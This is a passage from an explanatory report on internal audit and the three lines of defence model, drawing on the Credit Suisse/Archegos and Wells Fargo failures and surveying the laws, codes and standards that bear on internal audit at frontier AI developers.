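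Technology companies made up a fair part of Ege's sample, so the results do not come only from banks and utilities. Companies in computers, software and electronics had misconduct in 47 of 191 company-years, or 25%, and their internal audit scored below average. Utilities had misconduct in 3% of company-years and the highest average internal audit score of any industry. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of internal audit, because the two industries differ in many other ways and the study period began with the collapse of the dot-com boom.

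Another result is relevant to AI developers still run by their founders. After Ege's adjustments, a company whose chief executive was also its founder was about 10 percentage points more likely to have misconduct, a far larger difference than the one for internal audit. This estimate is based on only about 65 company-years, 15 of them with misconduct. Ege suggests that such founders may have too much influence over the company and its board. The study did not test whether good internal audit helps at these companies.

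Researchers will not be able to repeat Ege's study on AI developers, because there are too few of them. Suppose that internal audit cut misconduct at developers from 9.9% of company-years to 7.6%, as in Ege's main estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% threshold, a simple comparison would need the following number of company-years in each of two groups, one with good auditors and one without:

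*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.099 × 0.901 + 0.076 × 0.924) ÷ (0.099 − 0.076)² ≈ 2,400

A dozen developers would take about 400 years to supply the data, and no number of years would supply enough data on a catastrophe that might happen once or never.

A developer could learn more by running an experiment on itself. Suppose Tolland has 40 teams that each maintain some of its safety tests and monitors. The chief audit executive always audits the ten riskiest, because leaving those to chance would be irresponsible, and audits 15 of the other 30, chosen at random. At the end of the year, outside specialists who don't know which of these 30 were audited plant five faults in each team's work and count how many the team catches.

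If the audited teams catch 55 of their 75 faults and the unaudited teams catch 40 of theirs, Tolland has some evidence that its audits work. The evidence is weaker than 150 separate trials would suggest, because a good team will tend to catch all five of its faults and a bad team none. The teams might also have told each other what the auditors looked for, which would make the audits seem less useful than they were. But the test avoids the main problems in the published research, because Tolland chooses the audited teams at random, doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, and knows exactly how many faults there were to find.

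## How the three lines model has failed in banks

Investigations of two bank scandals give a better view of how the three lines work together than studies of internal audit alone, because the investigators read internal emails and minutes and questioned people who had received warnings. Both investigations examined only failures, so they show how the model can fail but not how often it does. At Credit Suisse, the first and second lines knew that a client had exceeded its risk limits and let it keep trading. At Wells Fargo, internal auditors knew about misconduct in the bank's branches but did not test the controls that should have prevented it.

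### Credit Suisse and Archegos

In March 2021 the Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when a client, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay its debts. Archegos was a family office, a private firm that invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, and its findings appear in the *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). The lawyers worked for a committee of directors, and their conclusion that nobody had told the board about Archegos favoured the board. But the bank's own records document the limit breaches, and the bank acknowledged the findings in its *Response to the Paul Weiss report* (2021).

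Archegos mainly used swaps, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos when certain shares rose and Archegos paid the bank when they fell. Archegos also gave the bank a deposit, called margin, to cover losses Archegos might be unable to pay. In 2019 Archegos asked for better terms, and the bank cut the standard margin on its swaps from an average of 20% of the shares' value to 7.5%. The deposit was also fixed in dollars, so if $100 million of shares doubled in value, the original $7.5 million deposit would cover less than 4% of the position.

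The bank accepted the lower margin because in 2019 most of Archegos's swaps were bets that shares would fall, which partly offset the bets on rising shares that Archegos held elsewhere in the bank. By 2020 the swaps were mostly bets on rising shares too, but the bank did not restore the old margin.

The first line consisted of the traders, their managers and a small risk unit inside the business. The second line was a separate credit risk department, which set two limits for Archegos. One was $20 million of "potential exposure", an estimate of what the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, leaving out the worst 5% of outcomes. The other capped losses in a simulated market crash at $250 million.

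| Date | Warning | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure was more than ten times its limit | Both lines | The credit risk department asked whether the business was comfortable with the margin, and the business said yes |
| July 2020 | The simulated loss reached $828 million | Both lines | They discussed a new margin system, then let the talks lapse |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure reached almost $530 million | Both lines | They switched to a milder simulated crash, in which Archegos still exceeded its limit |
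| September 2020 | An oversight committee heard about Archegos's large positions | Senior business and risk executives | They set no deadline and did not discuss Archegos again for more than five months |
| January 2021 | The credit risk department downgraded Archegos's credit rating | Both lines | They raised the two limits to $50 million and $500 million |
| 8 March 2021 | Archegos's swap positions were four times the next largest client's | The same committee | It decided to ask for $250 million if talks on margin stalled, but the bank never collected the money |

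Between 11 and 19 March the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion that it was owed on its gains. The following week, shares in ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest position, began to fall. On 24 March Archegos said it could not meet the next day's demand for cash. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer learned of the problem only that evening, and neither could recall hearing of Archegos before.

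### Why the warnings did not lead to action

The business was afraid of losing the client. Credit Suisse's contract with Archegos let it demand more margin at three days' notice. Staff cited this right as a reason not to worry, but regarded using it as a "nuclear" option. In February 2021, when the credit risk department suggested asking for another $1 billion, the business objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Archegos eventually agreed to $500 million, most of which was already at the bank. Credit Suisse had earned $16 million from Archegos in 2020, so the loss equalled more than 340 years of revenue at that rate.

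Both lines also discounted the bank's estimates of potential exposure, because these had fluctuated widely since the bank changed how it calculated them in January 2020. Staff were right that the model was poor, but its estimates could be too low as well as too high, and three weeks before the default its estimate was close to zero.

The simulated crashes were also flawed, because they assumed the whole market would fall together. Archegos could therefore improve its simulated results by betting against a share index. Those bets would pay off in a general crash, but they gave little protection if ViacomCBS shares fell alone.

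Some people did see the danger. Around September 2020, the credit analyst who covered Archegos told a supervisor that the risk unit inside the business had too few experienced people and was run by "a salesperson learning the role". The new head had previously handled sales to Archegos and had taken over after the last head died unexpectedly. The analyst and the supervisor kept pressing the business, but more senior risk managers did not support them with any urgency.

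In February 2021 software engineers told the head of the unit that applying the margin rules for Archegos's other account to its swaps would require another $3 billion in margin. Credit Suisse's investigators found no evidence that the credit risk department received this figure. The unit proposed looser rules that would have required about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored the proposal.

The third line had been more useful than the other two. Internal auditors had reviewed the bank's $214 million loss from the default of another fund, Malachite, in March 2020. They found that staff had paid too little attention to early warnings, including limit breaches, and had relied on fixed margins. The bank set up the oversight committee in response. But when risk staff searched for other clients with concentrated positions, they left out swaps like Archegos's because these were simpler contracts,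 so management did not correct the same faults there.

### Wells Fargo's internal auditors

To meet sales goals, thousands of branch employees at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, opened millions of accounts and moved customers' money without the customers' permission. The scandal broke in September 2016, when the bank settled with regulators and the city of Los Angeles. The independent directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) mainly blamed pressure from the managers of the retail business. It also found that the bank's central control departments deferred to those managers, who worked by the motto "run it like you own it".

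The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, brought a case against two internal auditors. David Julian was the chief auditor, and Paul McLinko was the audit director for the retail business. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) lists the warnings they received.

In January 2013 one of McLinko's staff passed on a message from the bank's head of investigations, who said that sales misconduct was still the number one concern and that sales goals caused much of it. McLinko did not recall telling Julian. In March both auditors saw figures showing that sales misconduct was the second most common subject of internal investigations, and Julian asked McLinko what audit work was under way. In October the Los Angeles Times reported on the misconduct, and Julian raised it with a committee of senior managers.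 In November McLinko received a notice about 177 bankers suspected of faking deposits into accounts. He later testified that he had not read all of it or shared it with Julian. From January 2014 the committee ranked sales conduct among the bank's five highest risks in almost every report.

In 2013 the auditors examined the team that oversaw sales conduct, and the OCC accepted that as enough for that year. Between 2014 and 2016 the auditors planned only one audit that would have tested for misconduct in branches, a review of how branches opened accounts. In October 2015 McLinko approved removing sales practices from that review. The board's audit committee still received reports in November and the following February that the audit would focus on "account opening and sales practices". Julian testified that he learned of the change only in March 2016. Later reports left out the reference to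 sales practices without explanation.

Julian also gave the board assurances unsupported by the auditors' work. In May 2015, soon after Los Angeles sued the bank, he told the board's risk committee that the audits had found nothing systemic, but the previous year's sales audits had covered telephone and online sales, not branches. By October 2015 the auditors had privately concluded that the bank's management of sales risk needed improvement, but they did not tell the board that it was weak until May 2017, after the bank had abolished the sales goals.

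The OCC gave several reasons for this inaction. McLinko wanted retail managers to think of the auditors as partners, promised them no surprises in reports to the board's committee, and let the retail business's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, edit a draft audit report. The auditors also relied on "business monitoring", which meant following the retail business's own reports and risk meetings. McLinko admitted that this could not establish whether any control worked. Julian argued that monitoring was appropriate while the business was changing its controls, but the OCC replied that controls are always changing, so by that reasoning auditors might never test them.

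### The penalties and the appeal

The OCC brought its charges in January 2020 and sought $2 million from Julian and $500,000 from McLinko. When they contested the case, it raised its demands to $7 million and $1.5 million, citing new evidence of how widespread the misconduct was. An administrative judge heard the case for 38 days and recommended the higher amounts, which the acting head of the OCC imposed on 14 January 2025.

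Both auditors appealed to a federal court. In April the OCC (2025) announced that it had settled with Julian for $100,000 and McLinko for $50,000, and had issued orders restricting their conduct. The settlements ended the appeal, so no federal court ruled on what the auditors had done. Later that year the OCC also settled with Russ Anderson for $0, after imposing a $10 million penalty on him, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*.

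Julian denies failing as chief auditor. In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, he calls the higher penalty retaliation for refusing to settle and accuses the OCC of trying to distract from its own poor supervision. An email from May 2015 offers some support for this. In it, an OCC examiner wrote that management was the problem and that focusing on the auditors was giving management "a 'free ride'". The OCC maintains that its case was fully supported.

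The small settlements are poor evidence that the auditors did their jobs well. Julian expected to win the appeal on a legal technicality, not on the facts, and the main facts come from Julian's own statements. In September 2016 Julian wrote to a colleague that the auditors probably had not tested for this kind of activity in the retail business, and later told the OCC that the audits were not designed to examine sales practices. The OCC found this reckless, but that finding is still disputed.

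### How well the critics' complaints fit

Critics had described several of these faults years before Archegos collapsed. In 2015, Arndorfer and Minto, whose work Schuett summarises, listed four weaknesses: incentives that favour profit, a second line too close to the business, a lack of skills in that second line, and internal audit that depends on individual auditors.

The complaint about incentives fits both banks. Credit Suisse's traders wanted to keep a client, and Wells Fargo's branch staff feared losing their jobs if they missed their goals. Pay did little to correct these incentives. In 2016 a committee of Wells Fargo executives recommended cutting Russ Anderson's bonus by only 4%, or $9,100, for how she had managed risk. Julian attended the committee to advise it on such matters, but the OCC found no evidence that he had mentioned its five formal criticisms of the bank's sales practices.

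Weak independence only partly explains the failure at Credit Suisse. The bank's credit risk department was formally independent of the business, but its staff still argued for temporarily relaxing a limit because Archegos was a "significant relationship". Moving a risk team out of the business may achieve little if the team still sees its job as helping the business keep its clients.

Credit Suisse had replaced experienced risk staff with junior ones, and the resulting lack of skills was a problem. But the analyst who dealt with Archegos every week was one of the people who best understood the danger. A senior manager willing to refuse Archegos's trades would have helped the analyst more than further training.

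Wells Fargo's internal audit department employed about 1,100 people but still depended heavily on individuals. One director was able to remove the most important question from the only relevant audit without the board's committee finding out. Arndorfer and Minto were right about this weakness. Better auditors would have helped, but so would a rule that the committee must approve such changes.

The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained in 2013 that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Both cases support this criticism. Credit Suisse's investigators found that the oversight committee gave its members false comfort. Its rules required members to refer a matter upwards only if they disagreed, and they readily accepted the business's proposals, so the warnings went no further. An oversight committee that agrees too easily may be worse than none, because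 people who have reported a danger to it can feel they have done their duty.

Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018) fear that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". At Credit Suisse, the two heads of the business each said that American swaps were not their responsibility. This was a serious failure, but it happened within the first line, where the model requires a clear owner.

Wells Fargo is a better example of how the three lines can make responsibility unclear. The auditors, Julian and McLinko, both argued that they did not have to tell the board about risks it had already heard of from others. This defence is available only when several groups report on the same risk. The OCC rejected it because it would let anyone escape the duty to report by pointing to somebody else who knew. An expert witness for McLinko also assigned most of his duties either to Julian or to the managers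 below him, so responsibility had become unclear even within the third line.

### Whether anything could count against the model

Defenders of the model can reply that these banks implemented it poorly. For this reason, Schuett treats past scandals as only weak evidence against the model. He also treats its popularity as only weak evidence in its favour, since companies may keep using it out of habit. The Credit Suisse case seems to support the defenders, since investigators found that the bank did not lack controls and processes and that its systems had identified the risk.

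Auditors would not, however, accept human error as the explanation for repeated failures of any other control. If kitchen staff fail to log the fridge temperature in most restaurants rather than just one, the rule is probably badly designed for busy kitchens. Similarly, the three lines model has a design problem if it works only when a risk analyst can persuade a profitable business to give up a client, even if every failure looks like someone's mistake.

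The number of scandals at banks that use the model cannot settle the matter. Suppose that 96% of all banks use it, the share that the Austrian, German and Swiss survey found among financial institutions. If the model had no effect, about 96% of the banks that suffered disasters would be users. If it halved the risk of disaster, the share would be:

(0.96 × 0.5) ÷ (0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04) ≈ 92%

Critics who point out that a failed bank had three lines of defence offer little evidence against the model, because nobody could tell 92% from 96% by studying a few dozen scandals.

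A fairer test would define good implementation before anything goes wrong. Researchers could score 200 banks on whether the second line can block a trade, how quickly limit breaches reach the board, and how many of the largest risks the auditors have tested. After five years they could compare the banks' losses. If the high-scoring banks had done no better than the low-scoring ones, defenders of the model could no longer blame its failures on poor implementation. If the high-scoring banks had done better, that would be weaker evidence for the model, because careful boards might explain both the high scores and the smaller losses.

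Nobody seems to have done a high-quality study of the whole model. Schuett knew of none in 2023, and quotes an earlier judgement by Power and colleagues that the model's effectiveness is "not based on any clear evidence". Companies also apply the model so differently that researchers may not be comparing the same thing.

Andersen and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing the model, in a study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark. They found that companies which followed first-line and second-line practices more closely had better financial results. This is mildly encouraging, but it may also be because profitable companies can afford larger risk departments. The finding doesn't cover the third line, and profit is a poor measure of protection against rare disasters, since Archegos was a profitable client until the week it defaulted.

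### Four lines of defence and five lines of assurance

Some critics would add lines to the model. Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line of defence for financial institutions, made up of supervisors and external auditors who work closely with internal audit. Several scholars and organisations gradually developed the five lines of assurance model, which also counts senior executives and the board as lines.

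Wells Fargo is a discouraging test of the fourth line, because the OCC was already supervising the bank. In 2010 the OCC told Wells Fargo to set up a companywide system for handling complaints, which could have exposed the misconduct earlier. American Banker reported that the OCC extended the deadline twice and closed the matter in 2013, although the bank had not fully complied. The OCC's own *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) identifies several missed opportunities from 2010 onwards, and finds that examiners paid too much attention to the bank's processes and too little to the information those processes produced. The US Treasury's inspector general also criticised the OCC's supervision in *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2021).

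Closer contact between supervisors and auditors might still have helped. In 2015 the OCC criticised the auditors' limited work on sales practices. The bank promised a comprehensive approach and named McLinko as one of the executives responsible for it, but a few months later he approved the narrower audit. If the OCC had been reviewing every change to the audit plan, it could have objected at once. But supervisors can ask to be notified of such changes without becoming a fourth line.

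A five lines model, which counts top executives and directors as lines of defence, would not obviously have helped Credit Suisse. Its top executives and directors failed to act because nobody told them about Archegos, and calling them a line would not have changed that. After the default, the bank adopted a more useful rule that requires staff to report a large breach of the potential exposure limit to the executive board, and then to the board's risk committee, if they have not corrected it within five days.

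Davies and Zhivitskaya report the objection that more lines would make the model too complicated. They also say that companies and regulators did not want structural changes, which explains why the alternatives have not spread but not whether they would work. More lines also cost more and can slow decisions. The best objection to both alternatives is that the warnings already existed in these two banks, and another group might have received them without acting.

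### What an AI developer is most likely to repeat

Of the banks' mistakes, AI developers are most likely to repeat Credit Suisse's habit of changing a limit or a test when a client failed it. Frontier developers write their own safety thresholds, and their methods of measuring dangerous abilities are new and change often, so staff who dislike a result will usually find a plausible reason to doubt it.

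Suppose Tolland's safety framework requires stronger security for any model that can complete 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model completes 31%. The research team points out that the evaluators changed the tasks in January and that the model may have seen some of the answers in training. It suggests an easier set, on which the model scores 22%, and then a new threshold of 25%. Each step might be reasonable by itself, but together they allow the model to pass without anyone improving the security.

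Tolland could keep the original threshold in force until somebody shows that the result is wrong, rather than suspending it as soon as somebody doubts the result. Any proposal to change a threshold that a model has already crossed should go to the board, with the original score beside the new one. Internal auditors could also list every test or threshold that the company changed within three months of a bad result. A long list would not prove bad faith, but directors should ask why the changes so often follow bad results.

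Competition could push a developer towards the same mistake. Credit Suisse's staff feared that Archegos would move to another bank, and AI researchers may fear that a rival will launch first. In 2019 Archegos told Credit Suisse that a competitor offered lower margins. Archegos later told the bank's credit risk department that its other banks charged higher margins than Credit Suisse did and adjusted them as its positions changed. If Tolland's executives say that rivals have dropped a safety test, the second line should ask them for evidence.

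A developer's auditors could also easily narrow an audit, as happened with the branch audit at Wells Fargo. An audit of model evaluations needs scarce specialists and access to secret material, so auditors who run short of time will be most tempted to drop the hardest technical question. They might check signatures and dates but not whether the tests would catch a dangerous model, and still call the work an "evaluation audit". The chief audit executive should need the audit committee's approval to remove such a question, and the auditors should state in the final report what they planned to examine and what they actually examined.

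The misconduct is less likely to recur in the same form at a frontier developer, which does not have thousands of branch employees with daily sales targets. Its researchers may also be freer to object than bank tellers are, but objecting may not be enough. Credit Suisse's analyst objected repeatedly through the proper channels, and the bank still kept accepting new trades from Archegos until the day Archegos defaulted.

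## What laws, listing rules and standards require

Banking has the strictest rules on internal audit, much stricter than those for AI developers. Supervisors expect every bank to have internal auditors, as Credit Suisse and Wells Fargo both did. The rules also cover what supervisors should do when a bank's auditors are weak.

### The rules for banks

The Basel Committee (2012) rewrote its guidance on internal audit after the financial crisis. The current version, *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), has 20 principles. Fifteen describe the internal audit function a bank should have, and five describe how supervisors should deal with it.

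The principles on access and independence are much like those in the profession's own standards. The internal audit function should be permanent, and its scope should include work the bank has outsourced. The Committee recommends that large banks use their own staff and hire outside experts only for particular audits. Those experts should work, if possible, alongside an employee who can learn from them.

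If a bank's risk team and senior executives disagree seriously about how much risk the bank faces, and the risk team hasn't told the board, the head of internal audit should do so. At an AI developer, this would apply if the chief risk officer thought a model was too dangerous to release, lost the argument with the chief executive and didn't tell the board.

Supervisors should meet the auditors regularly and may ask for their reports. If supervisors find the audit function inadequate, they should require the board to write a plan for fixing it, and can set a deadline. When the head of internal audit leaves, the bank should promptly tell its supervisor and explain why, and the supervisor should consider interviewing that person.

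These principles are guidelines, not law. The Basel Committee's members have agreed to implement its standards in full, but its guidelines only supplement those standards, and the Committee does not monitor whether countries adopt the guidelines. Their force comes from national supervisors, who can usually penalise a bank under national law.

In the EU, banks also follow the European Banking Authority's guidelines on internal governance, the current version of which has applied since 31 December 2021 (EBA, 2021). A bank may sometimes combine its risk and compliance functions under these guidelines, but it must keep internal audit separate from both. National supervisors must follow the guidelines or explain why they do not. The EBA (2026) said in July that it would finish a revised version by the end of the year.

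### The rules for AI developers

Six sets of rules and commitments affect the largest AI developers:

| | Who it covers | In force | Penalty | Internal audit function required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Companies that offer such models in the EU | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
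| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Similar developers | From January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| White House accord | Companies that signed it | September 2026 | None | Only an "internal team" |
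| New York Stock Exchange rules | US companies listed there | 2003 | Public reprimand or delisting | Yes |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Companies with publicly traded securities in the US | 2002 | For executives who wilfully certify false reports, up to $5 million and 20 years in prison | No |

The only clear "yes" comes from a stock exchange, whose rule was not written with AI in mind.

### Commitment 8 of the EU code

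The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose this risk unless the company shows otherwise. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the code's safety chapter.

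In Commitment 8 of the chapter, signatories promise to divide up responsibility for systemic risk. The four responsibilities match the three lines model closely:

| Responsibility | Who might have it | Place in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A risk or audit committee of the board | Governing body |
| Ownership | The head of research or head of product, and the managers below them | First line |
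| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer or similar executive | Second line |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive, a head of internal audit or a sub-committee | Third line |

The Code requires every signatory to assign all four responsibilities, including that of giving the board internal assurance about how well the company manages systemic risk. Signatories need to involve internal assurance providers, such as an internal audit function, only "if available". The Code also describes one arrangement that automatically counts as compliance, in which the person responsible for assurance has the support of "an internal audit function, or equivalent".

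A signatory must therefore arrange internal assurance but does not need an internal audit function. Gomez and colleagues also read the Code as letting the company decide how to structure its assurance and who provides it.

If Tolland signs the Code, it would clearly comply by giving the job to its chief audit executive and audit team. It could also choose a sub-committee of directors and hire an outside firm to do the work, which is probably acceptable because the Code lists a sub-committee as an option. Or it could choose its head of compliance, who reports to the chief executive, and argue that the compliance team is "equivalent", a word the Code does not define. An internal auditor would disagree, because compliance is part of the second line and the board would be hearing from management again.

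The Code is stricter about the second line. For automatic compliance, the executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. Anthropic would probably have failed this test in 2024, when its chief science officer was also responsible for its safety policy. Commitment 8 sets no matching condition for whoever provides assurance, and it does not protect them from dismissal or guarantee them full access to records. The board must, however, oversee whether they have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code thus adopts the three lines but omits most of the protections that make the third line independent.

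The assurance requirement is easier for smaller companies, whose boards can meet it by periodically assessing risk management themselves, for example by approving the company's yearly review of it.

That review, described elsewhere in the chapter, is closer to an audit than anything in Commitment 8. A signatory must carry it out at least every 12 months, and sooner after events such as a serious incident that casts doubt on the safety framework. The signatory must assess whether the framework's measures are suitable for the risks, which resembles a test of design effectiveness, and whether staff have followed them, which resembles a test of operating effectiveness. It must also record every departure from the framework and the reason for it. The Code does not specify who carries out the review, so the team that wrote the framework could do it, though internal auditors would be a better choice.

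The chapter also gives auditors criteria they would otherwise have to invent. A signatory must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the EU's AI Office and national authorities within two days of learning that its model was involved. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines cover only reports to the authorities, so Tolland could meet them all without telling a clinic that a model had changed its website.

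### Who has signed, and what the EU has enforced

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Commitment 8. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed. Companies that have not signed must still meet the Act's requirements but can choose how, so Meta has no specific duty to appoint anyone to provide assurance.

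The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The safety requests covered security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.

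In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their recent incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). None of the reported questions was about who gives the companies' boards assurance. Companies have therefore had little reason so far to worry whether their "equivalent" of internal audit is good enough.

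Several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers think the Commission should go further. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, they point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, and to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

### California and New York

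California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" for making sure that staff carry it out, and how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An internal audit function would count as one of these practices, but so would less demanding arrangements, such as a monthly meeting.

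SB 53 matters more to auditors because a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. If Tolland wrote in its framework that internal auditors would check every release decision, and then cancelled the audits to save time, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. Tolland's lawyers may therefore advise against putting a voluntary promise of internal audit in the framework, since that would make it binding.

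New York's RAISE Act was amended to follow California's law closely, but it will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. New York is also setting up an oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has staff who assess internal auditors, but the Act does not require AI developers to have an internal audit function.

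In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", in which they promise independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the approach as self-regulatory.

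On 3 December the White House announced that each company is to set up an internal team and appoint an outside auditor by 31 December, both to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are to follow by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

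This is the closest thing to a federal demand for internal audit at AI developers, but the announcement does not specify whom the internal team reports to. A team that monitors models and reports to an executive belongs to the second line. A company could instead put the team under its chief audit executive, who would then be running a control that internal audit should assess.

If a company hires its auditor on 31 December and the board committee meets on 31 January, the auditor has only one month to learn the company's systems and report. That may be enough time to judge whether some controls are well designed, but it is too short to show that staff carry them out reliably, especially as the minimum standards may not exist until the day of the meeting.

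### Stock exchanges and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The New York Stock Exchange requires each listed US company to have an internal audit function that gives management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management and controls. A newly public company has a year to set one up. Companies may outsource the work, but not to the firm that audits their accounts. The requirement also applies to companies with a controlling shareholder, including a founder, although the exchange exempts them from several of its other governance rules.

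The rule covers risk management in general, which could include the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. But it doesn't specify how many auditors a developer needs, what skills they must have or what they must audit, so a developer could comply with a few accountants who audit only expenses.

Nasdaq requires listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors, but not an internal audit function. It proposed requiring one in 2013 and dropped the proposal after companies objected. Anthropic went public on Nasdaq in November 2026, so exchange rules do not require it to have internal auditors.

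Companies listed on either exchange must comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Managers must assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the external auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. A newly listed company has until its second annual report to meet these requirements. The chief executive and chief financial officer must also personally certify each quarterly and annual report.

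If Tolland were listed, this work would include checking that the company counts customers' prepaid fees as revenue only once they have used the service, but not checking whether its hacking tests work. A serious incident could matter if Tolland had to disclose it to investors, because executives also certify the procedures for gathering such information. Those procedures could work as intended even if Tolland's models were dangerous, because they concern whether investors hear about the incident.

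Sarbanes-Oxley does not require companies to have internal auditors, but companies often use them to test financial controls. A developer that builds its audit team while preparing to go public may therefore hire mostly accountants. The board should check how many days the audit plan sets aside for model safety before relying on the team to cover it.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It is voluntary, but a company must meet every clause to be certified. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals. The auditors check whether the company's AI management system meets both the standard and the company's own rules, and whether staff follow it. The company must choose auditors who can be objective and impartial.

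Clause 9.2 requires internal audit only in a loose sense. The results go to the relevant managers, and the standard does not require a permanent function, a chief audit executive or a reporting line to the board. An engineer from another department could do the audit in a week. Top management has to consider the results in its periodic review, but they may never leave management. A certificate is still useful evidence that somebody checks the system, and third-line auditors could use those checks as a starting point.

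The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary and offers no certification. It recommends that organisations document who is responsible for AI risks and that senior leaders take responsibility for decisions about them. It also recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not help to build the system. A second-line team could fill that role. NIST's accompanying playbook says that some industries use three or more lines of defence, but that smaller organisations may find this impractical.

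### Should the law require internal audit?

Directors may already have part of such a duty. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular way of hearing about food safety. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks, but it left the choice of system to the board. Many large American companies, including AI developers, are incorporated in Delaware, and their directors could face similar claims after a disaster, though such lawsuits would not undo the harm to the victims.

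The best argument for a specific duty is that companies can abandon voluntary arrangements when they become inconvenient. Developers revised their safety frameworks repeatedly in 2026, and an executive with the power to do that can also disband an audit team. Competition makes this more likely, since audits take up the time of people who could be working on the next model. A law would require every developer it covered to spend that time.

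Internal auditors could also help a regulator with few staff. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter said in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page that they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Even a unit of that size could not follow daily work at every developer. The AI Office could assess developers' internal auditors and then use their work, as bank supervisors do.

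Opponents of a legal duty to have internal audit can reply that the evidence is too weak to justify one. Most studies show only that companies with better internal audit do better, and none concerns AI developers. Wells Fargo's fake-accounts scandal happened even though the bank had about 1,100 auditors and a supervisor overseeing them. A duty might also give the public false confidence, since a company can create an audit department much faster than it can find people able to judge a test for biological weapons risks.

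Auditors with some knowledge of AI are scarce, so it matters how many companies any duty covers. The Code's drafters assumed that the systemic-risk rules would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the AI Act's computing threshold within a few years. If each company needed six such auditors, 15 companies would need 90. If the threshold eventually covered 200 companies, they would need 1,200, and most of the companies would probably end up with auditors who could check only signatures and dates.

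A legal duty could also make auditors less well informed. Engineers may speak less freely to an auditor if the report might reach a regulator as well as the board. Bank supervisors accept this risk and can ask for internal audit reports. An AI law could let the regulator assess the audit function and see its plan, but limit when the regulator can demand interview notes.

The objections are strong against a rule like the New York Stock Exchange's, which requires companies to have an internal audit function but sets no standard for its work, and weaker against a narrow duty on the few largest developers. Such a law could require these developers to have internal auditors check every year whether the company has followed its own safety framework, and to tell the regulator when the chief audit executive leaves. The auditors would mainly compare the company's promises with its records, so they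 would not have to settle scientific disputes about dangerous abilities. Legislators would also have to stop companies from making vaguer promises in response, for example by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU Code does in part.

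## What AI developers have in place

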